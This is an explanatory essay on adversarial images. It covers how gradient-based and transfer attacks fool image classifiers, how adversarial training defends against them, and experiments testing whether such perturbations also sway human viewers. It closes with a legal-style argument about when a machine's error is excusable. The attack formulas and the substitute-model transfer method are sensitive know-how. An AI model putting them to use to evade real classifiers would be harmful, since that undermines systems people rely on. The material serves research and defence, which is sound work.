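# Human susceptibility to adversarial images as a standard for judging machine error

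## Adversarial images, pixel budgets and the idea of a reasonable error

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered to make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "school bus", give a wrong answer. The alteration is often too slight for a person comparing the two versions to notice, yet the classifier may call the school bus an ostrich. For some years the usual assumption was that people are immune to such alterations. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption thoroughly in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* and found that some alterations also sway people who see the picture for a fraction of a second.

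That finding is relevant to how we judge the machines. It seems harsh to count a machine's error as a defect if a competent person would also have gone wrong on the picture. An error that only the machine makes looks like evidence that it does not recognise objects in anything like the way people do. Both judgements need care, because "slight" and "also have gone wrong" can each mean several things.

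### Making an adversarial image

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A grey picture of $h$ by $w$ pixels has $hw$ numbers, and a colour picture has $3hw$, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the common convention of scaling each number to lie between 0 and 1. A neural-network classifier turns this list into a probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network assigns the right label a low probability.

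An attacker uses the same calculus but leaves the weights alone and changes the picture. The tool is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture: a list with one entry per pixel value, showing which way and how steeply the loss moves if that value rises a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the signs of those entries:

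$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the size of the step. Each pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change one network's answer for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". The pattern of changes added to the picture is called the perturbation.

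Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation for why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, and each pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$. No pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the total shift grows with the number of values. With $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about 0.96 for a picture of 3,072 values and about 47 for one of 150,528. Random noise of the same size does little damage because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. The calculation is exact only for a linear unit. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and their evidence was the success of an attack that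 needs so little computation.

One step is crude, and later attacks take many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of a small step and $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has strayed too far from the original picture. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, their hardest attack took 20 steps of size 2, never letting a value end more than 8 from where it began (on the scale of 0 to 255).

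Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and changes the picture to lower the loss for that label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the first report of adversarial images in deep networks, used targeted attacks. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen label, and printed a series of unrelated pictures that the network AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the scale of 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255. Targeted attacks are especially useful for comparisons with people because they yield a prediction about which wrong answer to expect.

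### The pixel budget

Without some limit the exercise is trivial. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier could then do its job. Researchers therefore set a pixel budget, usually written $\epsilon$, and they need a norm, a rule for boiling thousands of separate changes down to one number. Two norms dominate. If $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\delta_i$ the change to the $i$-th value,

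$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance in a space with one dimension for each value in the picture.

The same perturbation can have very different sizes in the two norms. If every one of $n$ values changes by the same amount $c$, the L2 size is $c\sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 picture measures 32 by 32 pixels and has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. Changing each by 8/255, or about 0.0314, gives an L2 size of $0.0314 \times 55.4 \approx 1.74$. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet, has 150,528 values, and the same change to each gives $0.0314 \times 388 \approx 12.2$. The L2 size is exactly seven times as large because the picture is seven times as wide and seven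 times as high. An L2 figure is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the picture. It also depends on the scale of the values, so 1.74 on a scale of 0 to 1 is about 443 on a scale of 0 to 255.

These conversions give the maximum L2 size. A perturbation that moves only one value by 8/255 has the same L-infinity size but an L2 size of only 0.03. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses the standard budgets, which are 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. Spread evenly, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows each CIFAR-10 value to move by about 2.3/255. An attacker could also use the whole budget to move one value by half its range.

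Neither norm measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and leave the search for a better measure to others. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give a counterexample in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If a whole picture shifts sideways by one pixel, a person will hardly see the difference, but for most pictures the change is large in every such norm.

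### Transfer and robust training

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. Researchers call an attack with full access to the model white-box, and one without it black-box. A black-box attacker may be able to submit pictures and record the answers, train a substitute network on them, attack the substitute, and use the resulting pictures on the real target. This method depends on transfer, which means that a perturbation built using one model also works against another. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transfer.

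Early on, Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transfer unevenly from one model to another. They built perturbations of handwritten digits that fooled one model every time, and these caused error rates of 2% to 87% in other models. Perturbations built on a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100, whereas random noise of greater average size caused no errors. Attacks on human viewers have to rely on transfer, because nobody can compute a gradient for a brain. Attackers can make transfer more likely by building one perturbation against many networks at once. Elsayed and colleagues did this with ten networks, then tested the pictures on two they had held back. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the network and the kind of picture. When they flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, the held-back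 networks changed their answers on at most 1.5% of pictures, so the attacks depended on the perturbation's detailed pattern.

Robust training, also called adversarial training, means teaching a network on adversarial images with their original labels so that it learns to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits and cut the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its general form,

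$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

in which the inner part finds the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget for each training picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to keep the average loss low even so. Their CIFAR-10 network got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right, where ordinary training of the same design reached 95.2%. Under direct attack at a budget of 8/255 it scored 45.8%. Perturbations carried over from a separately trained robust copy left it at 64.2%, and those from a standard copy, one trained on ordinary pictures only, at 86.0%. The best figures have since risen a good deal: Bunzel lists a CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack. The cost has not gone away, though, and on ImageNet the robust models in his survey average 8.5 points less on unaltered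 pictures than standard models of the same architecture. Nor does resistance to attack bring human-like judgment with it automatically. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, showed people pictures built to make robust networks disagree. Seventeen other robust networks matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

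### What counts as a mistake

Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial image as one that causes a mistake, not one that causes a departure from human judgment. If the term meant an image on which the machine and people disagree, no image could be adversarial for people, and it would make no sense to ask whether people fall for them. They compare this to a program that tests whether numbers are prime, where the goal is the correct answer, regardless of what a hurried person would guess.

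There is no such proof of correctness for pictures. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people gave the unaltered picture, on the assumption that the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. The standard therefore still depends on human judgment, in this case that of people who saw the clean version. The assumption can fail. If human viewers no longer see the original class in an altered picture, but the test still scores it by the old label, the picture is an invalid image, and a classifier that gives a different label may not have made a mistake.

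Their second point is that an adversarial image need not be imperceptible. Changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives, so a definition that required invisible changes would again exclude human victims from the start, and people could hardly fail a test limited to such changes. Their own perturbations, at 32/255, were large enough to notice on the screen but small enough that viewers with unlimited time generally still named the original class. Gilmer and colleagues use the same broad definition, an input designed to cause a mistake, and observe that much of the research had narrowed the term to small changes to a correctly classified picture.

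### Three meanings of "people make this error too"

Suppose a classifier and a group of people label the same 100 altered pictures and each get 20 wrong. People make this error too in the sense that they err as often, but the two sets of 20 might have no picture in common. The equal error rate may be a reason not to expect better results from replacing the classifier with people, but it doesn't help defend any particular answer.

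A stronger claim is that people and the classifier err on the same pictures. Some overlap will arise by chance. Two independent labellers who each make 20 errors on 100 pictures would coincide on about four, so only an overlap well above four suggests that the same pictures are hard for both. Chance overlap grows when one side fails often. If the classifier gets 90 of the 100 wrong and people get 20 wrong, about 18 of the 20 human errors would fall among the classifier's by chance alone. People who view pictures briefly also misjudge unaltered ones, and an error they would have made anyway is not evidence that the perturbation affected them.

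The strongest claim of shared error is that people and the classifier give the same wrong answer to the same picture, such as calling a certain cat a dog. This suggests that something in the picture points both of them towards "dog". How much this adds to the weaker claim that both get the picture wrong depends on the available answers. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, two labellers can easily be wrong about a picture in different ways. If the only options are "cat" and "dog", anyone who gets a cat wrong must say "dog", so the two claims are equivalent.

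A shared bias, by contrast, is a shift in people's choices in the same direction as the network's, whether or not their answer is wrong. Elsayed and colleagues isolated it by perturbing a picture of, say, an aeroplane towards "dog" and asking people to choose between "dog" and "cat". Both answers are wrong, so the error rate cannot change, but the share of people who choose "dog" can. That share would be half if the perturbation had no effect. A bias can also appear when nearly all answers are right. If 97% of viewers call a clean picture a cat and 94% do so after the alteration, the perturbation has swayed some of them, but a typical viewer still answers correctly, and few make the same mistake as a network that answers "dog".

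### The reasonable person

The law of negligence provides a model for excusable error. A court asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. The reasonable person is competent but not infallible, and someone who took proper care and still caused harm is not negligent. Judging machines against people likewise uses an outside benchmark and tolerates some failures.

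A reasonable error, on this model, is one that a competent person would also be liable to make, given the same picture under stated conditions. The definition must specify how often people make the error, since one viewer in fifty will get almost anything wrong. The viewing conditions matter even more. Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and followed it with a masking pattern. A classifier's error that counts as reasonable by the standard of those viewers might seem absurd to someone with a minute to look. The team chose the short exposure partly because researchers believe it makes the brain process images more like a network in which signals pass once, from input to output. That is a sound reason to use short exposures in an experiment, but it does not by itself justify judging machines against hurried viewers.

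## The experiments in which perturbations swayed people

Attacks on human viewers have to rely on transfer. People also name common objects so reliably that a weak effect may not show up in their answers. Elsayed and colleagues therefore showed the pictures so briefly that viewers made mistakes even on unaltered ones. Five years later, the same seven researchers and four others published *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). They lifted the time limit and used much smaller perturbations. They also changed the question people had to answer, which affects what each study can tell us about error.

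### Ten networks and 38 people

The 2018 experiment used ten networks built from six published designs. All were convolutional, meaning that each layer passes small filters across the picture to pick up local patterns. Elsayed and colleagues put a layer imitating the retina in front of each network. Because the eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, this layer blurred the picture increasingly towards its edges, by an amount calculated from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. Without it, many of an attack's changes could be fine details near the edges, which would affect a network but which a person looking at the centre would miss.

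The pictures came from ImageNet and showed three pairs of familiar classes: cats and dogs ("pets"), spiders and snakes ("hazard"), and broccoli and cabbage ("vegetables"). The attack changed each picture in small gradient steps until the networks' combined answer switched to the other class in the pair. The team kept a picture only if it fooled all ten networks, so people saw the most effective attacks rather than a typical sample. The team also discarded pictures whose colour gave the class away, such as those with large green lawns, which nearly always showed dogs.

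In each trial, the viewer looked at a cross in the centre of the screen for half a second to a second. The picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These masks cut short the visual processing that would otherwise continue after the picture disappeared. The viewer had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog". The 38 participants completed between 140 and 950 trials each. In a published review of Elsayed and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked whether people might have pressed the wrong button by mistake, since the assignment of classes to buttons varied between sessions. The final paper mentions labels beside the buttons and practice trials with feedback, and such mistakes should in any case have been as common in the control conditions.

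### What the four conditions rule out

In the clean condition, people saw the original photograph with its contrast slightly reduced. The adversarial condition added a perturbation aimed at the other class in the pair, with a budget of 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The team had compressed every picture's pixel values to between 40 and 215 to leave room for the perturbation, so a change of 32 is 18% of that range.

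Any strong pattern laid over a photograph may make it harder to recognise, so comparing these two conditions would not prove much. In the flipped condition, people therefore saw the picture with the perturbation upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and mix of fine and coarse detail, and differs only in how it lines up with the picture. If people make more mistakes with the upright version, the presence of a strong pattern alone cannot explain the difference.

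Veerabadran and colleagues describe two other explanations that this control doesn't rule out. First, a perturbation that lines up with the picture may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, whereas an upside-down one would cover them only by accident. Second, viewers have only two buttons, so someone who can no longer make out the cat, and sees nothing else in its place, will still press "dog" about half the time.

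The false condition controls for both the perturbation hiding parts of the picture and a general preference for one answer. It uses pictures that belong to neither of the two classes offered, such as an aeroplane, with a slightly larger perturbation budget of 40/255. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to choose "dog" over "cat", and a general preference for one answer cancels out because the team targeted each class equally often. People can therefore choose the targeted class more than half the time only if the perturbation contains something that points them towards it.

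Another reviewer suspected that the choice of classes explained the results, because cats and dogs look alike in a brief glimpse and people may confuse them with or without an attack. But that would raise the error rate in all three conditions: clean, adversarial and flipped. It could not by itself produce a difference between a perturbation and its flipped copy, or push answers about an aeroplane in the targeted direction. Similarity may still have helped, since it is presumably easier to make a viewer mistake a cat for a dog than for a truck. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about absurd confusions, such as mistaking a school bus for an ostrich.

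### How many people, and how many mistakes

In the false condition, Elsayed and colleagues found a bias towards the targeted class in all three groups. It was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for pets and weakest for vegetables. The bias was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones. They suggest that people felt more confident when the perturbation had influenced them.

The perturbations also caused mistakes. People were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) but marginal for the hazard group (p = 0.05). The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, gives the number of people who did worse in each comparison and the attack's success on the two held-back networks for each group.

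| Group | People | Did worse than on clean pictures | Did worse than on flipped pictures | Attack success on the two unseen networks | Same, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 | 87%, 89% | 1.3%, 1.5% |
| Hazard | 24 | 19 | 16 | 85%, 87% | 0%, 0.5% |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% |

By chance alone, about half the people would do worse on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones. Across the three groups, 61 of 91 did, or two thirds, although many people appear in more than one group. So the effect does not come from a few unusually susceptible viewers, but it is too weak to show in everyone. In the vegetable group, the attack carried over least well to unseen networks, yet the share of people who did worse on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones was the largest, at 23 of 32. Success against other networks is evidently only a rough guide to success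 against people.

Veerabadran and colleagues report the same data again as their Experiment 1 and include how many extra mistakes people made, which these counts don't show. Averaged over the groups, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for adversarial pictures than for flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66), which is a medium-sized effect by convention. Because the participants are the same 38 people, the two papers provide only one piece of evidence.

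Replacing the flipped pictures with adversarial ones cut the unseen networks' accuracy from between 85% and 95% to between 6% and 17%. The networks lost 72 to 89 percentage points, depending on the network and the group, while people lost 4 to 9 under viewing conditions that the team had chosen to bring out human mistakes. In their slides for a talk that September, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) conclude that people are "much more robust" than the models, even with limited time.

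### The time limit

The reviewer who raised the similarity of cats and dogs also called the time limit a "strong assumption" and pointed out that people generally see the world without a time limit.

Limiting the exposure makes the effect of a perturbation easier to detect. A person with a clear view recognises a cat by a wide margin, and a perturbation can reduce that margin without changing the answer. A brief, masked exposure narrows the margin, so the same reduction now produces mistakes. The number of mistakes therefore depends on how far the experimenters narrow the margin, and the figure of 4 to 9 points could be quite different at longer exposures.

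The 2018 evidence on longer viewing is thin. Four of the six people who briefly saw an altered picture of a spider called it a snake, as did one of the four who briefly saw the unaltered picture. When the team later sent the altered picture to 13 people who could look for as long as they liked, none of them called it a snake. This was a single picture, selected because it worked so well. In their slides, Elsayed and colleagues say more generally that the transfer to people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. One exception is the cat that opens the earlier version of the paper, which looks strikingly like a dog after the attack, however long one looks at it. Elsayed and colleagues note that this cat already resembled a dog and that they did not use it in the experiment.

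One of the reviewers had suggested testing longer and shorter time limits. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested one more condition, in which 50 people recruited online classified the cat and dog pictures from Experiment 1 with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for adversarial pictures and 8.9% for flipped ones, a gap of 4.6 points (Cohen's d = 0.45).

The effect persisted with longer viewing, at least for cats and dogs at this large budget. The gap falls within the range for brief viewing, but the two figures are hard to compare because one comes from people at home on their own screens and covers only one of the three groups. Veerabadran and colleagues treat the result as a possible weakness of Experiment 1. If a perturbation covers a cat's distinguishing features, people can't recover them by looking longer, and some of the mistakes under brief viewing may have the same cause.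 A few of these pictures may also look like the wrong animal on close inspection. Error rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. People with enough time still got 86.5% of the adversarial pictures right.

### Pairs of pictures and no time limit

In Veerabadran and colleagues' next three experiments, participants compared two nearly identical versions of one photograph instead of saying what a picture showed. They saw the versions side by side for as long as they wished and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because both versions have the same main content, a faint difference between the perturbations may be enough to sway the choice.

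The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, of which 4 and 8 are standard. The team attacked six networks at once and made the perturbations work under random rotations, shifts and changes of size, because online participants would view the images on different screens from different distances. They again used a retinal layer. In 2018 they had suspected that this layer helped the attack carry over to people and that a smaller budget would also work. Smaller budgets did work, but the team could not find a reliable benefit from the layer.

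Each participant made 104 choices. Eight of these were checks with an obvious answer, for instance a dog beside a cat with the question of which was more cat-like, and the session ended for anyone who failed one check (two in Experiment 4). The experiments differed in the pair on display:

| Experiment | The two versions | People | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% | Partial eta squared | Cohen's d at a budget of 2 |
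|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 3 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 4 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.25 | 0.18 |

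The cat and the omelette are examples from experiments that used many pictures and several target classes. The fourth column gives 95% confidence intervals for the bias across all budgets combined. The bias grew with the budget and was reliably above zero for all four target conditions in each experiment, though some classes swayed people more than others.

Partial eta squared can be large even when the shift in people's choices is small, because it compares the average shift with the variation between participants. Each person's average over 96 real choices is fairly stable, so a shift of a few percentage points stands out clearly against that variation. By the usual conventions, anything above about 0.14 counts as large, but a value of 0.29 here means that the shift is consistent, and the shift can still be only four percentage points.

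### Sharpness, distortion and odd questions

Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in each of these experiments. In Experiment 2, a perturbation that raises the networks' confidence that a picture shows a cat may simply sharpen the picture, and one that lowers it may blur the picture. People who think a sharper cat looks more like a cat would then agree with the networks just because of the sharpness.

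In Experiment 3, both versions of the image carry the same perturbation, but in one it is mirrored, so the two patterns have the same strength and statistics. The left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do, which makes a mirrored copy a stricter control than the upside-down one used in 2018. However, the same pattern can be more or less visible depending on where it falls on the image. In a separate test, people found the version with the unmirrored perturbation more distorted, so participants could have chosen it for that reason. Veerabadran and colleagues report that perceived distortion did not explain the choices.

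Experiment 4 best answers both worries. Participants saw the same pair of images with two different questions, in alternating blocks. For example, they were asked which omelette looked more like a cat in one block and which looked more like a truck in another. A participant who always picked the sharper image, or always the more distorted one, would average 50%, because that habit would help the predicted direction under one question and hurt it equally under the other. To score above 50%, people had to respond differently depending on the question. The experiment also answers the objection about similar classes, since the target pairs were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock.

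The weakness here is the question, which Veerabadran and colleagues call "seemingly nonsensical". An omelette doesn't look like a cat, and participants may have had different ideas of what was wanted. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) add in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They compare this with other findings in which weak signals guide people's choices without awareness or confidence. The team told participants to use their own judgment, but also said it would compare their answers with a machine's, which makes the task a little more like studies in which people try to guess a machine's label.

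Experiment 4 also cannot clearly show whether the perturbations biased people toward a specific class, such as cats, or a broader category, such as animals, because all four pairs of targets matched an animal with a manufactured object. Someone who picked the version with more fur-like texture for "cat" and the one with straighter edges for "truck" would score above chance. Elsayed and Mozer describe the effect as "a hint of cat", but a hint of animal would produce much the same result. People would still share that bias with the networks, but it would be coarser than the labels suggest.

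Several other checks supported the result. The bias did not come from a few unusual pictures, and among perturbations of the same budget, the more conspicuous ones did not sway people more. Across about 1,500 pairs, the size of the human bias also rose with the bias of a network that the team had not attacked. These correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29, so a network's response to a particular pair predicts little about how people will respond to it.

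### Two kinds of network

In Experiment 5, Veerabadran and colleagues tested which networks produce the perturbations that people respond to most. They compared convolutional networks with self-attention networks, which divide the picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. The convolutional design is based partly on the anatomy of vision, unlike the self-attention design. The team trained both kinds on the same data, and their accuracy on ImageNet was almost equal, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

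Before Experiment 5, a version of Experiment 4 tested perturbations from each kind of network. People chose in the predicted direction 51.5% of the time with convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with self-attention ones. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.062). In Experiment 5, 396 people saw the two kinds of perturbation side by side, both aimed at the same class with a budget of 16, and chose the version that looked more like that class. They preferred the self-attention version at a rate 10 to 13 percentage points above chance (Cohen's d = 0.91).

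This is by far the largest effect in the paper, but it does not establish that people see more as self-attention networks do. Both versions of the picture were aimed at the same class, so Experiment 5 lacks the reversal of the question that makes Experiment 4 convincing. If people simply favoured the version with more visible structure, whatever the question, the outcome would be similar. The team ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but the perturbations from self-attention networks follow the edges in the picture more closely, and people's preferences correlated with the strength of those edges, though only at 0.16. The gap was one point in the comparison where a preference for visible structure would have cancelled out.

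The experiment does support the more modest claim that the agreement between networks and people cannot depend on a close resemblance between the network's architecture and the brain's, since both kinds of network predict human choices. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that networks and people have both become sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, which the perturbations exploit.

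### Two points against thirty-five

Veerabadran and colleagues report one direct comparison between people and a machine on the same task. In Experiment 4, at a budget of 2, people chose in the predicted direction on 52% of trials, where guessing would yield 50%. A network that the team had not used to build the perturbations did so on 85.3%.

One way to get a feel for these numbers is to suppose that a viewer follows the perturbation on a share $s$ of the trials and guesses on the rest. The rate of predicted choices is then

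$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

which gives $s = 0.04$ for people and $s = 0.71$ for the network. On this simple model, the perturbation decided one human choice in 25 and about seven in ten of the network's.

An effect this small can still be reliable. If the team spread the 96 real choices evenly over the four budgets, each person made 24 at a budget of 2. Someone guessing would make about 12 of those in the predicted direction, and a rate of 52% raises that to about 12.5, a difference too small to detect in one person. Over 389 people, though, it adds up to about 187 extra choices out of 9,336. Chance alone would typically shift the total by around 50 in either direction, so a small bias very likely exists.

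Veerabadran and colleagues suggest inattention as a minor reason for the weak human response, because a person who isn't looking will be right half the time. It cannot explain much of the gap. To bring a true rate of 85.3% down to 52%, participants would have had to ignore the pictures on 94% of trials, and the checks would have caught them. Veerabadran and colleagues give more weight to differences between people and these networks. People learn from a far richer world than a collection of photographs and use vision for much more than naming things. They perceive scenes as objects in three dimensions, and their brains have extensive feedback connections, which standard networks lack.

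The comparison is less exact than the figures suggest, however. Because 52% is rounded to a whole number, the network's bias could be anywhere from 14 to 24 times the human one. The human effect is also smallest at the budget of 2. Across all budgets in Experiment 4, people were 5 to 7 points above chance, and no network can be more than 50 points above it. If the network did at least as well at the larger budgets as at the smallest, its average bias was about five to ten times the human one. The unseen network was also probably more like the attacked networks than any person is, having been trained in a similar way on similar pictures. Some of the 35 points may reflect that similarity more than a general weakness of machines.

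Despite these results, people and networks remain far apart in their susceptibility. If anything, a choice between two pictures makes the network look better than it is, because it hides what happens when the network has to label a single picture. Elsayed and Mozer point out that machines no longer identify the original class after such an attack, while people still see it clearly.

### A bias is not yet an error

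Neither study shows that people with unlimited time are fooled by perturbations of 2 out of 255, though the two are easily combined into that claim. In Experiments 2 to 4, either both versions of the photograph showed a cat or neither did, so participants could not choose wrongly. These experiments demonstrate only a shared bias. The same is true of the false condition in the 2018 study, because every available answer was wrong.

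The evidence for shared error is much narrower and consists of two results. In Experiment 1, with a budget of 32 and an exposure of 63 or 71 milliseconds, people made 4 to 9 extra mistakes per hundred pictures. In the untimed version with cats and dogs, at the same large budget, they made 4.6 extra mistakes, though the perturbation may have merely hidden the animal rather than misled them. The results at small budgets and with ample time are evidence against shared error. Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to classify single adversarial pictures directly, and the participants made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16.

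The two kinds of result are compatible, and the idea of a margin may explain how they are connected. Suppose the evidence for "cat" in a clear photograph exceeds the evidence for "dog" by ten units, and a perturbation shifts the balance by one unit toward "dog". The viewer still answers "cat". The shift affects the answer only if the margin has shrunk to less than one unit, as it might in a glimpse, or if the experimenter removes the margin by showing two versions of the same picture. A small bias would then cause errors mainly in poor viewing conditions. This reading is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it, because Veerabadran and colleagues measured errors and bias in different tasks, mostly with different people and different limits on perturbation size.

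The same perturbation is enough to change a standard network's answer, and one that biases the network usually also makes it err. Experiment 4 shows that when such a network calls the omelette a cat, people lean very slightly towards "cat" too. This is some evidence that the network has responded to a feature that is also meaningful to human vision, but it is no evidence that a person would have said "cat".

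### Replications

Both studies come from the same circle of researchers, and no direct replication of either appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026. The only later change to the 2023 paper is *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024), which concerns picture credits and references.

Related studies differ in their pictures or methods, and they do not all agree. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that people's answers remain "highly stable" under small perturbations from standard models, but not under those they built with robustly trained ones. The result for standard models fits the low error rate that Veerabadran and colleagues found in direct classification. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports the opposite, that pictures from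 common attacks do fool people, and contrasts this with the 2018 result for viewers who have enough time. If that is right, the original label may no longer describe some of those pictures. In the most recent comparison, Reznik and colleagues gave 60 people unlimited time, but the pictures came from an image generator and not from perturbed photographs, so the study does not test either of the earlier effects.

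## The case that errors people share are excusable

Perturbations rarely cause outright human mistakes, but suppose that an altered photograph of a cat makes both a network and competent viewers answer "dog". It is natural to blame the photograph, much as we would blame the hot air for a mirage and not the traveller who saw water. The reasoning behind this reaction can be set out in four steps:

1. Human judgment determines the right label for a picture.
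2. If a picture leads competent people to the same wrong answer as the classifier, under the same limits, the picture itself is misleading.
3. An observer who goes wrong because of misleading evidence, and not through a lack of competence or care, is not at fault.
4. The classifier is therefore not at fault for its error on such a picture.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines ideas from research on vision, machine learning and law. No author states it as a whole, and some of the connections between the ideas are weak.

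The claim about labels has the clearest source, since Elsayed and colleagues scored answers against the label that people gave the unaltered picture. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, adds that although people invented the categories "dog" and "bus", a statement that a particular thing is a dog can still be true or false. Otherwise the argument would defeat itself, because nobody could be wrong about a picture that everybody calls a dog. The people who set the label must therefore be better placed to judge the picture than the people who get it wrong, either because they saw the clean photograph or had longer to look.

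Nobody seems to have defended the second claim in this form. It rests on an inference to a common cause. A network and a brain differ greatly, so if both answer "dog", the most likely explanation is something in the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly suggest that both have become sensitive to the same regularities in natural images. But two witnesses who misread the same number plate may both be short-sighted, and someone with good eyesight could settle the matter by looking at the plate. If viewers with more time correctly name the cat, the altered picture still contains enough information for the right answer and misleads only observers with certain limits. A defender of the claim would then have to show that those limits are themselves excusable.

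The third claim comes from the law of negligence and needs some interpretation when applied to a classifier, which cannot be careless. Calling a classifier "not at fault" presumably means that the error doesn't reveal a defect in its design.

### Curves with a known right answer

The second claim would be easier to assess with a measure of difficulty that did not depend on people's answers. Kindermans and Staats (2022) built one for an artificial task in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. The network classifies 60-by-60-pixel pictures of curves by whether the curve crosses itself.

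In the version they analysed most closely, 1,200 random numbers define each curve through the formula

$$\Theta(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{300} (a_i, b_i)\,\sin(\omega_i t + \phi_i)$$

which gives a position on the page for each value of $t$. A program computes 100 points along the curve, joins them with straight lines and checks whether any of the lines cross. This settles the right label without asking anyone. The program then draws the picture by shading each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point.

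Every step from the 1,200 numbers to the finished picture is differentiable, so an attacker can change the curve instead of the pixels. Kindermans and Staats used this to measure how close a curve lies to the true boundary between crossing and not crossing. They moved the numbers in a direction likely to create or remove a crossing, with L2 budgets that doubled from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recomputed the true label each time. They took the smallest budget that changed the label as their estimate of the distance, which is an upper bound because a better search might find a smaller change. They chose the direction using a network trained on a different family of curves, so that the estimate was less likely to be affected by the errors of the network under study.

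An error far from the boundary is blatant, but one close to it is excusable in the sense that a very slightly different boundary would have given the right answer.

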